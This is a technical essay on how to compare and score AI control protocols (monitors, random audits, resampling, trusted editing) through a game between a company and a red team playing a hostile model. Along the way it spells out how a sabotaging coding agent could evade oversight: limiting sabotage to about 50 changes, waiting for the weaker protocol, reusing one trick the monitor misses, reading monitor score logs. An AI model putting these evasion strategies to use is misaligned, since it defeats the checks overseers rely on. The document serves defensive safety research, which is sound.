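| Defence | Slowdown | Error rate if 20% are saboteurs | Error rate if 1% are saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 1% |
| Voting | At least 2 | 10% | 0.03% |
| Spot-checking | About 1.1 | At most 1.8% | At most 0.07% |

Spot-checking is faster and more accurate than voting when there are many saboteurs. When there are few, voting is more accurate but takes about twice as long. Voting roughly squares the fraction of saboteurs, which helps a lot only when that fraction is already small.

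Modelling both defences together also showed how to combine them. Sarmenta assigns each result a *credibility*, the probability that it is correct given how many workers returned it and how many spot checks those workers have passed. The project repeats a task until some result's credibility reaches a chosen threshold. In simulations with 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, this method reached an error rate of one in a million while slowing the work by a factor of about 3. Voting alone would slow it by a factor of more than 32 to reach the same error rate.

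The design of this comparison, which uses the same attackers and the same two scores for every defence, can be reused for control protocols, but not all of its results can. The model assumes that saboteurs act independently. Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues (2009), in *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms*, point out that the other defences they review assume this too, and they show that error rates under voting are much higher when saboteurs coordinate. Resampling is a more extreme case because all the samples come from one AI model, so in effect either none of the workers are saboteurs or all of them are. If all of them are, there is no honest majority, and the factor $f/(1-f)$ in the spot-checking bound becomes infinite.

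Part of the spot-checking argument still holds then, because spot checks limit the number of bad results from each saboteur. Suppose the coding agent submits 1,000 changes, the company inspects each with probability 2 percent, and on finding sabotage it withdraws everything the agent has ever submitted. An agent that sabotages every change is then almost certain to lose them all. Its best plan is to sabotage about 50, which gives it a 37 percent chance of escaping detection and leaves about 18 bad changes in place on average. Without the withdrawals, an agent that sabotaged everything until it was caught would get about 49 through. Withdrawing changes helps only with harm that the company can still reverse.

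## When one protocol can be ranked above another

A company can plot each protocol in the common game as a point on a graph, with its safety value on one axis and its usefulness on the other. One protocol *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Here are four protocols with invented scores:

| Protocol | Safety value | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 |
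| B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.90 |

B dominates D, so a company that cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose D. Among A, B and C, no protocol dominates another. The protocols that nothing dominates make up the *frontier*. A, B and C are all on it if the company must pick a single protocol, but C drops out if the company can choose between protocols at random.

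### Mixing two protocols

Suppose the company tosses a coin at the start, keeps the result secret, and uses A or B throughout. Usefulness is an average over honest runs, so the mixture's usefulness is exactly halfway between the two, at 0.775. For safety, let $S_A(\rho)$ be the probability of no harm when red plays $\rho$ against A, and $S_B(\rho)$ the same for B. Then

$$\min_\rho\;\tfrac12\big[S_A(\rho)+S_B(\rho)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\min_\rho S_A(\rho)+\tfrac12\min_\rho S_B(\rho)=0.945.$$

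The left side is at least as large because red has to use one strategy against both protocols. The mixture scores at least 0.945 and 0.775, so it dominates C, which scores 0.94 and 0.75.

If red finds out how the coin landed, it can play its best response to whichever protocol is running, and the safety value is exactly 0.945. If it can't find out, the gain from mixing depends on whether the two protocols have the same weakness. If one attack is the best response to both, mixing still gives 0.945, but if the weaknesses differ, the gain can be large. For example, always guarding the same door has a safety value of 0, while the coin-tossing guard has a safety value of 0.5.

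The safety value also depends on when the company makes the toss. Suppose the company tosses again for each change, and the agent can tell which protocol is running before it writes. An agent with one attack to make will then wait for a change that B handles, and the safety value falls back to 0.90. Tossing after the agent submits its change avoids this.

Statisticians use the same method for tests. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) shows that randomising between the best available tests and tests that ignore the evidence can produce any ROC curve, however irregular.

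### A safety floor or a weighted score

The company still has to choose a point on the frontier. It can set a safety floor, such as 0.95, and take the most useful protocol that meets it. Without mixing, only A meets this floor, with a usefulness of 0.60. Using A with probability 5/9 and B otherwise also gives a safety of at least 0.95, and raises usefulness to 0.76. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) applies a similar rule to classifiers, where the user caps one error rate and then chooses among the classifiers within that cap.

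The other way is to use the weighted sum $W$, with weight $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on usefulness. A has the highest $W$ when $w$ is above about 0.80, and B has the highest when it is below. C isn't best at any weight. The company's choice jumps from B to A as $w$ rises past 0.80, whereas raising the floor moves the choice gradually along the line between them. Anywhere on that line, each additional point of safety lowers usefulness by 3.9 points.

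For rare catastrophes, the trouble with a weight is that it combines two numbers that nobody knows. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is hostile, and let $H$ be the cost of serious harm, measured against the total value of the honest work. If a hostile model contributes nothing useful, a protocol's expected value is

$$(1-p)\,\mathrm{Use}-p\,(1-\mathrm{Safe})\,H.$$

This ranks protocols in the same order as $W$ does when $w/(1-w)=pH/(1-p)$, so A beats B when $pH/(1-p)$ exceeds 3.9. For A to win, the harm must outweigh the value of all the honest work by a factor of about 385 if the chance of hostility is 1 percent, and about 3,900 if it is 0.1 percent. A weight of 0.8 could express either belief, so a reader can't tell from the weight alone which one was assumed.

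A floor needs no estimate of $p$, but it doesn't account for the size of the harm. The game's harm score is 1 whether sabotage leaks one customer's record or destroys every backup, so two protocols can both meet a floor of 0.95 while their failures differ enormously in severity. Safety above the floor also doesn't count, so a company that follows the rule strictly will accept a drop in safety value from 0.999 to 0.951 for a tiny gain in usefulness. Finally, the floor applies to a single deployment. If a hostile model works in twenty independent deployments, each with a safety value of 0.95, the chance that none of them suffers serious harm is 36 percent.

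The company could set separate minimum safety scores for repairable and irreversible harm, which seems better than either rule alone. But each added score makes it rarer for one protocol to dominate another, because it has to beat the other on three or four scores instead of two.

### Rankings that hold whatever the stakes

When one protocol dominates another on the graph, the ranking holds for every weight. It may not hold under a different definition of harm, because the safety value is calculated using a particular one. For monitors and other sources of information, there is a stronger kind of ranking that doesn't depend on the stakes.

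The statistician David Blackwell developed it around 1950. Monitor X is *more informative* than monitor Y if someone who sees only X's output could imitate Y by adding random noise. The noise, called a *garbling*, must not depend on whether the change is harmful. Take three monitors:

| Monitor | Alarms on sabotaged changes | Alarms on honest changes |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 10% |
| Y | 40% | 5% |
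| Z | 30% | 1% |

A company with X can match both of Y's rates exactly by ignoring half of X's alarms at random. It can therefore do anything with X that it could do with Y, no matter how common sabotage is or how bad the harm would be.

Whether X or Z is better depends on how many changes people can inspect, because neither can be made to match the other by ignoring or adding alarms at random. If the company ignores X's alarms at random until they fall on only 1 percent of honest changes, as Z's do, they catch 8 percent of sabotage, compared with Z's 30 percent. If it adds random alarms to Z until they fall on 10 percent of honest changes, as X's do, they catch 36 percent, compared with X's 80 percent. With 20 inspections per 1,000 changes, people find the sabotage 16 percent of the time using X and 31 percent using Z. With 100 inspections, they find it 80 percent of the time using X and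 36 percent using Z.

Blackwell's theorem shows that this kind of reversal is unavoidable. If X can't imitate another monitor, Y, then Y is worth more for some decision. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves this with a zero-sum game in which one player picks a decision rule for Y's owner and the opponent picks noise to add to X. Suppose that for every decision rule, some noise lets X's owner do as well as Y's. Then, in equilibrium, a single choice of noise works against every decision rule, which is possible only if the noise turns X's output into exactly Y's output.

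Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two possibilities, harmful or honest, the comparison depends only on the two error rates. Goela and Raginsky (2018) describe this geometrically in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*. Each monitor has a region containing every pair of false-alarm and detection rates it can achieve, including by randomising. One monitor is more informative than another exactly when its region contains the other's. If the two ROC curves cross, neither monitor ranks above the other.

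Many pairs fail this test. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues call Blackwell's ranking "a demanding condition", especially when each source gives only one observation (*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, 2019). Summary scores don't solve this problem. Two sets of judgements can have the same score for telling cases apart and still support opposite decisions at different thresholds, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on how people learn to judge probabilities.

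Sabotage also comes in more than one kind, which makes the ranking rarer still. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, considers an overseer who doesn't know whether an agent is honest or is deviating in one of two ways. The overseer can use one of two monitors, with these chances of an alarm:

| | Honest | First deviation | Second deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor P | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Monitor Q | 1/2 | 3/5 | 4/15 |

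P is better than Q at telling apart any two of the three possibilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it can be less useful to an overseer deciding whether to audit. This happens if all three possibilities are equally likely and the payoff is 2 for letting an honest agent continue, 1 for auditing a deviating one, and 0 for a mistake. Under P, the two deviations set off an alarm half the time on average, just as honesty does, so the best average payoff is 2/3, the same as with no monitor. Under Q, deviating agents set off fewer alarms on average than honest ones, so the overseer should audit when there is no alarm, which raises the average payoff to 32/45, or about 0.71. Liu also proves that no number of independent observations makes P more informative than Q.

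If neither monitor ranks above the other, a company may still want to know how much it could lose by choosing the wrong one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the *informativeness gap* between two predictors as the largest advantage that one has over the other across all decisions. To keep the gap finite, the paper scales the payoffs so that, for any action, the payoffs from the two outcomes differ by at most 1. This works well for everyday forecasts, and the paper tests it on language models that predicted the weather and the price of Bitcoin. It is less helpful for catastrophes, because a gap of 0.01 could be trivial or disastrous depending on what a payoff difference of 1 represents.

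### When the opponent has information too

Blackwell's theorem concerns one decision-maker facing chance. Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found the corresponding condition for two opponents. If two arrangements each specify what blue and red know, the first is at least as good for blue in every zero-sum game exactly when adding noise to *blue's* information in the first gives the same result as adding noise to *red's* information in the second. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, say more simply that a player benefits when her own information improves or her opponent's gets worse.

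Suppose the company replaces its monitor with a more informative one, but the agent can read the log of new scores. Both sides now know more, and Pęski's condition generally does not rank the two arrangements. The upgrade may help or hurt, depending on what the agent can do with the scores. If the company keeps the log private, only blue's information improves, and the upgrade can't lower the value of any zero-sum game.

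The restriction to zero-sum games matters because, as Gensbittel and colleagues point out, better information can weaken a player's position in other games. The control game is effectively zero-sum only if red cares about nothing but harm.

Both theorems also assume that chance decides the facts the players are trying to learn, but in the control game, red writes the change that the monitor scores. The imitation argument still works only if the same noise turns X's output into Y's for every text that red could write. X may catch twice as much sabotage as Y in a test set and still always miss a trick that Y sometimes catches. A red team that knows the trick will use it, so ROC curves measured on a test set can't establish that one monitor is better in Blackwell's sense. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022), which extends these comparisons to teams, notes that many pairs of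 information sources are incomparable even by Blackwell's original criterion. It would be surprising to find a comparable pair among monitors that read code written by an opponent.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose a red team that knows nothing about the monitor makes one harmful change. As before, reading the monitor's alarms catches it 60 percent of the time, and a random audit with the same 20 inspections catches it 2 percent of the time. Neither plan discards honest work, so monitoring looks thirty times better.

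Now suppose that harm takes 50 changes and the company can prevent it by catching any one of them. The red team has also found a trick that the monitor catches only 10 percent of the time, and it uses this trick in all 50 changes. The monitor's misses are fully correlated, meaning that it flags either all 50 changes or none. It therefore still catches the attack 10 percent of the time. The audit draws afresh for each change, so it catches the attack with probability

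$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64.$$

The two cases differ in the number of changes, the red team's knowledge, and the correlation between misses. Separating these differences shows which matters most.

| | One change | 50 changes, correlated misses | 50 changes, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a 60% catch rate | 60% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| Monitor with a 10% catch rate | 10% | 10% | 99.5% |
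| Random 2% audit | 2% | 64% | 64% |

Even the weaker monitor is much better than the audit when misses are independent. Correlated misses put the audit ahead of both monitors, though only narrowly ahead of the stronger one. The audit's figure is the same in both columns because the company makes the random draws and red cannot correlate them.

Most real attacks would fall between these two cases. Suppose the 50 changes need $g$ unrelated tricks, and the monitor catches or misses each trick as a whole, with a 10 percent chance of catching it. The monitor then catches the attack with probability $1-0.9^{g}$, which is 61 percent for nine tricks and 65 percent for ten, so the ranking reverses between nine and ten tricks. Neither laboratory would find this threshold by measuring how often its protocol catches a single change.

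Mu and colleagues prove that two sources Blackwell's criterion can't rank on one observation may have a definite ranking after many. A ranking can also disappear as observations are added. In one of their examples, two observations from the first source are more informative than two from the second, but three from the first are not more informative than three from the second. The result might make repeated attacks easier to analyse, but it assumes independent observations, and a red team that reuses its best attack makes them dependent.

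### Cycles

Comparing protocols in pairs can fail to produce a ranking. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70 percent of the time. The second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60 percent of the time. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, give each player a single number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

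No choice of ratings could have got all three right. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$, ratings can reproduce the results exactly only when every three players satisfy

$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki}=p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji}.$$

A cycle of wins in one direction must be exactly as likely as the same cycle in reverse. For the three Go programs, the probability is 0.42 in one direction and 0 in the other. Balduzzi and colleagues split any set of results into each player's average, which ratings can capture, and a cyclic remainder. In rock-paper-scissors, every average is zero, so the whole game is cyclic.

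Protocols don't play against one another, but they can form a cycle when testers compare them attack by attack. Suppose they stop three attacks at these invented rates:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Trusted editing | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Resampling | 50% | 10% | 90% |

Editing does better than monitoring on two of the three attacks, resampling does better than editing on two, and monitoring does better than resampling on two. A laboratory that tested only one pair would report a clear winner, and three laboratories that each tested a different pair would contradict one another even if none of them made a mistake.

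The safety value can't produce a cycle because it gives each protocol one number, which here is 0.10 for all three. The company can do better by picking one of the three at random and hiding the result. Every attack then fails half the time, so the safety value rises to 0.50. Balduzzi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rock-paper-scissors, where the only "team" that nobody can beat on average is an equal mixture of all three.

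Another weakness of averages is that they depend on how many times each attack appears in the test set. If the testers add a near-copy of attack 1, monitoring's average rises to 60 percent and editing's falls to 40, although neither protocol has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid this with *Nash averaging*, which treats evaluation as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the agents and the other picks the hardest mix of tasks, so adding a copy of a task doesn't affect the result. When they applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best programs, which had looked superhuman on a plain average.

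A method that ignores copies also gives testers no way to mark a task as important, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out, and the result may rest on a few tasks. The method needs scores on a common scale, too. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) replaces raw scores with grades based on which quarter of the field an agent falls in on each task, and can still find the strongest agent against an adversarial choice of tasks. Grades would make it easier to combine results from different laboratories. But they would also give the same mark to a protocol that stops 60 percent of attacks and one that stops 99 percent, if both were in the top quarter, and that difference is most of what matters for safety.

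### The case for a common game, and the case against

The main reason to put every protocol into one game is that it shows what a ranking depends on. The inspection budget determines whether monitor X or monitor Z is better, how heavily safety is weighted determines whether A or B is better, and the number of unrelated tricks an attack needs determines whether the monitor or the audit is better. Two laboratories that disagree about monitoring and auditing may find that one assumed an attack needs a single trick and the other assumed twenty. They can then measure how many tricks an attack needs.

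The main argument against ranking protocols in a common game is that it produces a single score, which people will trust too much. With a weight of 0.80 on safety, A scores 0.912 and B scores 0.910. With a weight of 0.79, B is ahead by about the same margin. Nobody knows the right weight to two decimal places, and the safety values also have measurement error. A company can reply that it will publish both scores and the weight at which the order changes. This is the right thing to publish, but readers will still quote the ranking.

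A related worry is that whoever writes the game decides the result. If the testers had never thought of attack 3, monitoring would have won easily, with a safety value of 0.50 against 0.10 for the other two, instead of tying with them. Balduzzi and colleagues say their own method is only as good as its data ("garbage in, garbage out"). A common game doesn't solve this problem, but separate experiments also leave out attacks, usually different ones, and nobody can tell from the percentages. With a shared list, anyone who finds a fourth attack can add it and recompute every protocol's score.

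Some critics will also find the worst case too pessimistic. Balduzzi and colleagues call the adversarial approach "a harsh master", and add that users may have good reason to disagree with the weights it selects. A company could reject a useful protocol because of an attack that no existing model can carry out. The remedy is to limit red's options explicitly, for instance by assuming that the model can repeat the same sabotage in at most 90 percent of samples. The critics and the company can then argue about whether 90 percent is right, which is more useful than arguing about pessimism in general.

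These replies are convincing for conditional rankings and much less so for unconditional ones. A common game can support the claim that a monitor with a 10 percent catch rate beats a 2 percent audit when a 50-change attack needs at least ten unrelated tricks, but not the general claim that monitoring is better than auditing.

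## Estimating a protocol's safety from red-team runs

Nobody can compute the safety value of a real protocol, because it is a minimum over every strategy an untrusted model could use. Laboratories estimate it instead, by having a red team attack the protocol and recording how often harm gets through. In game-theoretic terms, the red team is searching for its best response. If it tries only the strategies in some set $R$, the laboratory measures

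$$\min_{\rho\in R}\;\Pr\nolimits_{\pi,\rho}[\text{no harm}]\;\ge\;\mathrm{Safe}(\pi).$$

The minimum safety over a few attack strategies can't be lower than the minimum over all of them. Apart from sampling error, the measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the protocol's safety, and a better search can only lower it.

Sampling error can also make a protocol look less safe than it is. Suppose the red team tries ten attacks, each of which the protocol stops 80 percent of the time, and runs each attack 50 times. Some attacks will do better than others by luck, and the protocol will appear to stop the most successful one only about 71 percent of the time. The laboratory can correct this by rerunning that attack on fresh tasks, but reruns won't reveal attacks that the red team never thought of.

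### Two red teams of unequal skill

Suppose protocol A has a true safety value of 0.85, and its red team finds the best possible attack, so the laboratory measures 0.85. Protocol B has a true safety value of 0.80, because the best possible attack on it succeeds 20 percent of the time. B's red team finds only an attack that succeeds 10 percent of the time, so the laboratory measures 0.90. B therefore appears to be five points safer than A, although its true safety value is five points lower.

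If a red team finds a share $\eta$ of the achievable harm, a protocol with safety value $S$ gets a measured score of $1-\eta(1-S)$. If both red teams had found half the harm, A would have scored 0.925 and B 0.90, which are too high but in the right order. The comparison is therefore fair only if $\eta$ is the same for both protocols. Giving both red teams the same budget and methods does not guarantee that they find the same share.

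Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured this share directly in a version of Texas Hold'em poker. They attacked very simple strategies, for which they could calculate the most that any opponent could win. One of their search methods looked a few moves ahead using a hand-written rule of thumb, and the other trained a neural network to exploit the particular strategy under attack.

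| Strategy under attack | Share of possible winnings found by the hand-written search | Share found by the learned search |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 99% | 69% |
| Plays at random | 65% | 99% |

The hand-written search did so well in the first row because its rule of thumb exactly matched what an always-calling opponent does. If a red-team method found 99 percent of the harm against protocol A and 65 percent against protocol B, the measured scores would be 0.85 and 0.87, which is the wrong order. If a second method found 69 and 99 percent, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.80, which is the right order but twice the true gap. Using both methods on both protocols and keeping the lower score for each would give almost exactly the true values.

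More options can make a search weaker. Timbers and colleagues found that the hand-written method did better with a short menu of bets than with a longer one that included all the same bets. General skill isn't enough either. In Leduc, a small poker game, a near-perfect program won 0.72 per game from a weak one, while an opponent trained specifically against the weak program won about three times as much. A laboratory that uses one excellent all-purpose red team on every protocol may likewise miss most of the harm.

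The results of two separate red teams can be used to estimate roughly how many attacks both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 working attacks and the second finds 10, of which 6 are also on the first list. The second team found half of the first team's attacks, so if it found half of all attacks, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 16 different attacks, which leaves 4. This calculation assumes that the two teams' discoveries are independent. But attacks that are hard for one team to find are probably hard for the other, so more than 4 probably remain. Similarly, programs written by separate programmers tend to fail on the same inputs.

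The worst case also leaves out how hard an attack is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. An opponent playing its best response beats both every time, but the first is clearly the better player. A laboratory could show how hard attacks on a control protocol are to find by publishing the harm found after one day of searching, ten days and so on. If the figure is still rising when the search ends, the estimate of safety is plainly too high. If it has levelled off, the red team may have found the best attack, or it may have missed a better one.

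### Building the game from runs

Attacking each protocol separately wastes information, because an attack that one red team finds may also work against a protocol that nobody has tried it on. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* is a method for combining these results. Researchers developed it for games that are too complicated to write down but can be simulated. They have used it to study auctions and financial markets and to rank strategies for defending computer networks (see the survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024).

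The analyst starts with a short list of strategies for each player, simulates every pairing, and records the average payoffs in a table, which can be solved like any small game. Each player then searches outside the list for a best response to the other's strategy in that solution. Any strategy that does better joins the list, and the analyst runs the new pairings and solves the larger table. The process stops when neither search finds an improvement.

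In the invented cycle, for example, monitoring, trusted editing and resampling each stop a different one of three attacks 90 percent of the time. The analyst starts with only monitoring and attack 1, and blue secretly chooses at random among its listed protocols.

| Round | Listed protocols | Listed attacks | Apparent safety value | Actual safety value against all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
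| 1 | Monitoring | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Monitoring | 1, 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Monitoring, resampling | 1, 3 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 4 | Monitoring, resampling | 1, 2, 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 | All three | 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Monitoring stops attack 1 nine times in ten, so it looks excellent until Red finds attack 3. Blue responds by adding resampling, which stops attack 3. The best mixture in round 3 uses monitoring one third of the time and resampling two thirds, and it stops attacks 1 and 3 each 63 percent of the time. Red then finds attack 2, which this mixture stops only 23 percent of the time. Blue changes its mixture and then adds editing, after which neither side can improve.

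In this example, finding a best response only requires checking three attacks. For a real model, finding one is the hard part. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, in a method they call *policy-space response oracles*. Once the opponent's mixture is fixed, the game becomes a problem for a single learner, so ordinary training methods apply. The learner plays many games against opponents drawn from that mixture, and the trained strategy is added to the list.

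The choice of mixture affects what the learner finds. A learner that trains only against the current solution can overspecialise and do badly against strategies the solution leaves out, so Lanctot and colleagues give every strategy on the list at least a small probability. A blue team that tunes its protocol only to the latest attack may likewise reintroduce a vulnerability it had fixed. Wellman and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which mixture is best for a given game. Researchers are also still changing the search step. For example, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the new strategies.

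Results in Leduc poker show that testing against fixed opponents can rank a less secure method first. Programs trained by Lanctot and colleagues won more against a fixed set of opponents than programs from a rival method. Later in training, however, the rival method's programs were harder for a best response to exploit.

Filling the table can take a great many runs. If every entry is a probability and there are $K$ entries, a standard bound guarantees that all of them are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability $1-\delta$, once each has at least

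$$m=\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For three protocols and three attacks, with an error of at most 5 points and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 1,180 runs per entry. For ten protocols and a hundred attacks it is about 2,120 per entry, or more than two million in total. Analysts can save runs by dropping pairings that are unlikely to affect the solution. They can also correct for luck. In one simulated market, where each run took seven hours of computing, adjusting for how strong consumer demand happened to be cut the number of runs by up to half. For control protocols, the difficulty of the tasks could play the same role.

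### What the remaining regret bounds

The usual measure of how far a solution is from equilibrium is *regret*, the most a player could gain by switching to another strategy. In round 3, red's regret is zero if the analyst counts only attacks 1 and 3, but 40 points if the analyst also counts attack 2. If the red team had overlooked attack 2, the process would have stopped in round 3 with a regret of zero and a safety value nearly three times the true one.

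Wellman and colleagues point out that adding strategies to a game cannot lower the regret of a given solution. Regret over the tested strategies is therefore a lower bound on the true regret. If the latest search gains red 3 points, the protocol is at least 3 points worse than its score in the table. A search that gains nothing puts no upper limit on what a better search would gain, unless the game is small enough to test every possible deviation.

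The analyst also cannot rely on steady progress. The survey gives an example of a game with four strategies, where adding them one at a time produces solutions whose true regret is 3, then 4, then 5, and finally zero. An analyst who stopped after the third strategy would have the worst solution of the four. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case the search may have to list every strategy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors and in the cycle above. Listing three attacks is easy, but it is impossible to list every text that a language model could write.

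The table can establish how well blue does against the listed strategies. Apart from sampling error, blue's solution in round 3 stops attacks 1 and 3 at least 63 percent of the time. This is useful when blue wants to know whether a protocol withstands a particular set of attacks, and a laboratory should publish that set along with the figure.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Computer vision researchers have made this kind of measurement for years. An *adversarial example* is an image changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of images it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Robust accuracy and the safety value are both worst cases, so testing with real attacks gives only an upper estimate of either.

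By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with a fixed *threat model*, a precise statement of what the attacker knows and may do. For one standard collection of small images, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each colour value by at most 8 parts in 255. The organisers run the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry, so the inventors of a defence no longer choose their own red team.

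This made results comparable and exposed many inflated ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that their robust accuracy had been overestimated, often by more than 10 percentage points. But the comparison is valid only under the stated threat model. The same paper describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across those attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

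The shared suite, AutoAttack, didn't replace attacks fitted to each defence. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 percent. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5 percent, and a simple attack adapted to that defence reduced it to 7.4 percent. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has produced, and AutoAttack now issues a warning when its results show a similar pattern.

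Croce and colleagues also excluded some kinds of defence, including randomised ones, because standard attacks often fail on them even when the defence adds little protection. A benchmark for control protocols can't adopt that rule, because random audits work by keeping the attacker from predicting what will be audited. Its organisers would instead have to repeat each attack many times, so testing each entry would take more compute.

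Even attacks with the same name can differ in strength. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each attack the same number of queries. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from any attack. One well-known attack scored 90.9 percent in one software library and 26 percent in another. They found that such gaps often come from small details, such as how many times the attack restarts. Two laboratories could therefore describe their red teams identically and still run searches of very different quality. The scores are also relative, so an attack can get full marks while missing a weakness that all the others miss too.

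The practice is much the same in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that AutoAttack still severely overestimates the robustness of one class of defences.

Security tests for AI agents are less mature. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most use a fixed attack strategy, and that defences typically do worse once attackers can adapt to them. Most published tests also omit the false-alarm rate, so in the control game's terms they measure safety but not usefulness. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95 percent of attacks but is impractical because it also flags 40 percent of legitimate behaviour.

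A common standard is harder to write for language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that text has no natural equivalent of the 8-in-255 limit, that researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack, and that people were still finding better attacks than automated searches could. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that outside researchers broke more than 50 published defences in earlier work, but warns that fewer people will test defences this way for language models because the models are expensive to attack.

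The common game can supply the missing threat model, since it already specifies what red knows and may do. A shared set of attacks would give every protocol the same minimum test. Each protocol would also need its own attackers, with equal budgets and freedom to adapt. Its published score should be the lower of its safety scores on the shared attacks and against its own attackers.

### What a clean record can show

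Suppose a red team settles on one attack and runs it 300 times independently, and the protocol stops it every time. If the attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all 300 runs fail is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is below 5 percent whenever $p$ is above about 1 percent, so the 95 percent upper confidence bound on $p$ is about 1 percent. For $n$ runs with no successful attack, the bound is roughly $3/n$. Each run is a whole deployment, so 300 runs in the coding example means 300,000 changes.

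The red team attacks in every run, so a laboratory doesn't have to wait for a model to turn hostile, and the attacks often succeed frequently enough for their success rate to be measured. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent one-sided false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference), distinguishing a safety value of 0.85 from one of 0.80 takes about 710 runs of each protocol. The safest protocols are the hardest to rank, since distinguishing 0.995 from 0.99 takes about 3,700 runs of each.

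*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean record should shift belief from the hypothesis that a system causes harm at a given rate to the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The paper measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of one hypothesis. The following results are for a test of 520 prompts with no harmful response.

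| Higher of the two harm rates | Evidence for the lower rate | Probability of the lower rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits | 93% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 bits | 56% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits | Under 51% |

At the 1 percent rate, the higher hypothesis predicts about five harmful responses in 520, so seeing none is informative. At 0.01 percent, both hypotheses predict a clean record almost every time. A laboratory would need 29,956 independent clean trials to have less than a 5 percent chance of passing a system with a 0.01 percent harm rate. A single failure is much more informative than a clean record at such low rates, carrying about 26 times as much evidence in Kaur's comparison at 0.01 percent.

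A larger test is only one way to get more evidence. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign then gives 3.17 bits of evidence for safety, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1 percent rate. If the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of safe ones, five failures together give only 2.92 bits. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers, but the formula behind them is general. Writing $q_1$ for the success rate against unsafe systems and $q_0$ for the rate against safe ones, each failed campaign contributes

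$$\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|\ \text{bits}.$$

The quality of a red team depends on how well its campaign separates safe systems from unsafe ones, so a high attack success rate does not prove that the team is good.

To estimate $q_1$, Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a system known to have the dangerous ability. The equivalent for a protocol would be a planted flaw. The laboratory could make a copy of the monitor that ignores every change to one folder, and count the campaigns in which the red team finds the flaw. A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, so the count could overstate how well the red team finds flaws. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, because it requires a protocol already known to be acceptably safe.

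Trials are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one after seeing the last result, has run only one campaign. Likewise, three hundred runs of a finished attack against a control protocol measure how often that attack works, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a different team starting from scratch would find a better one.

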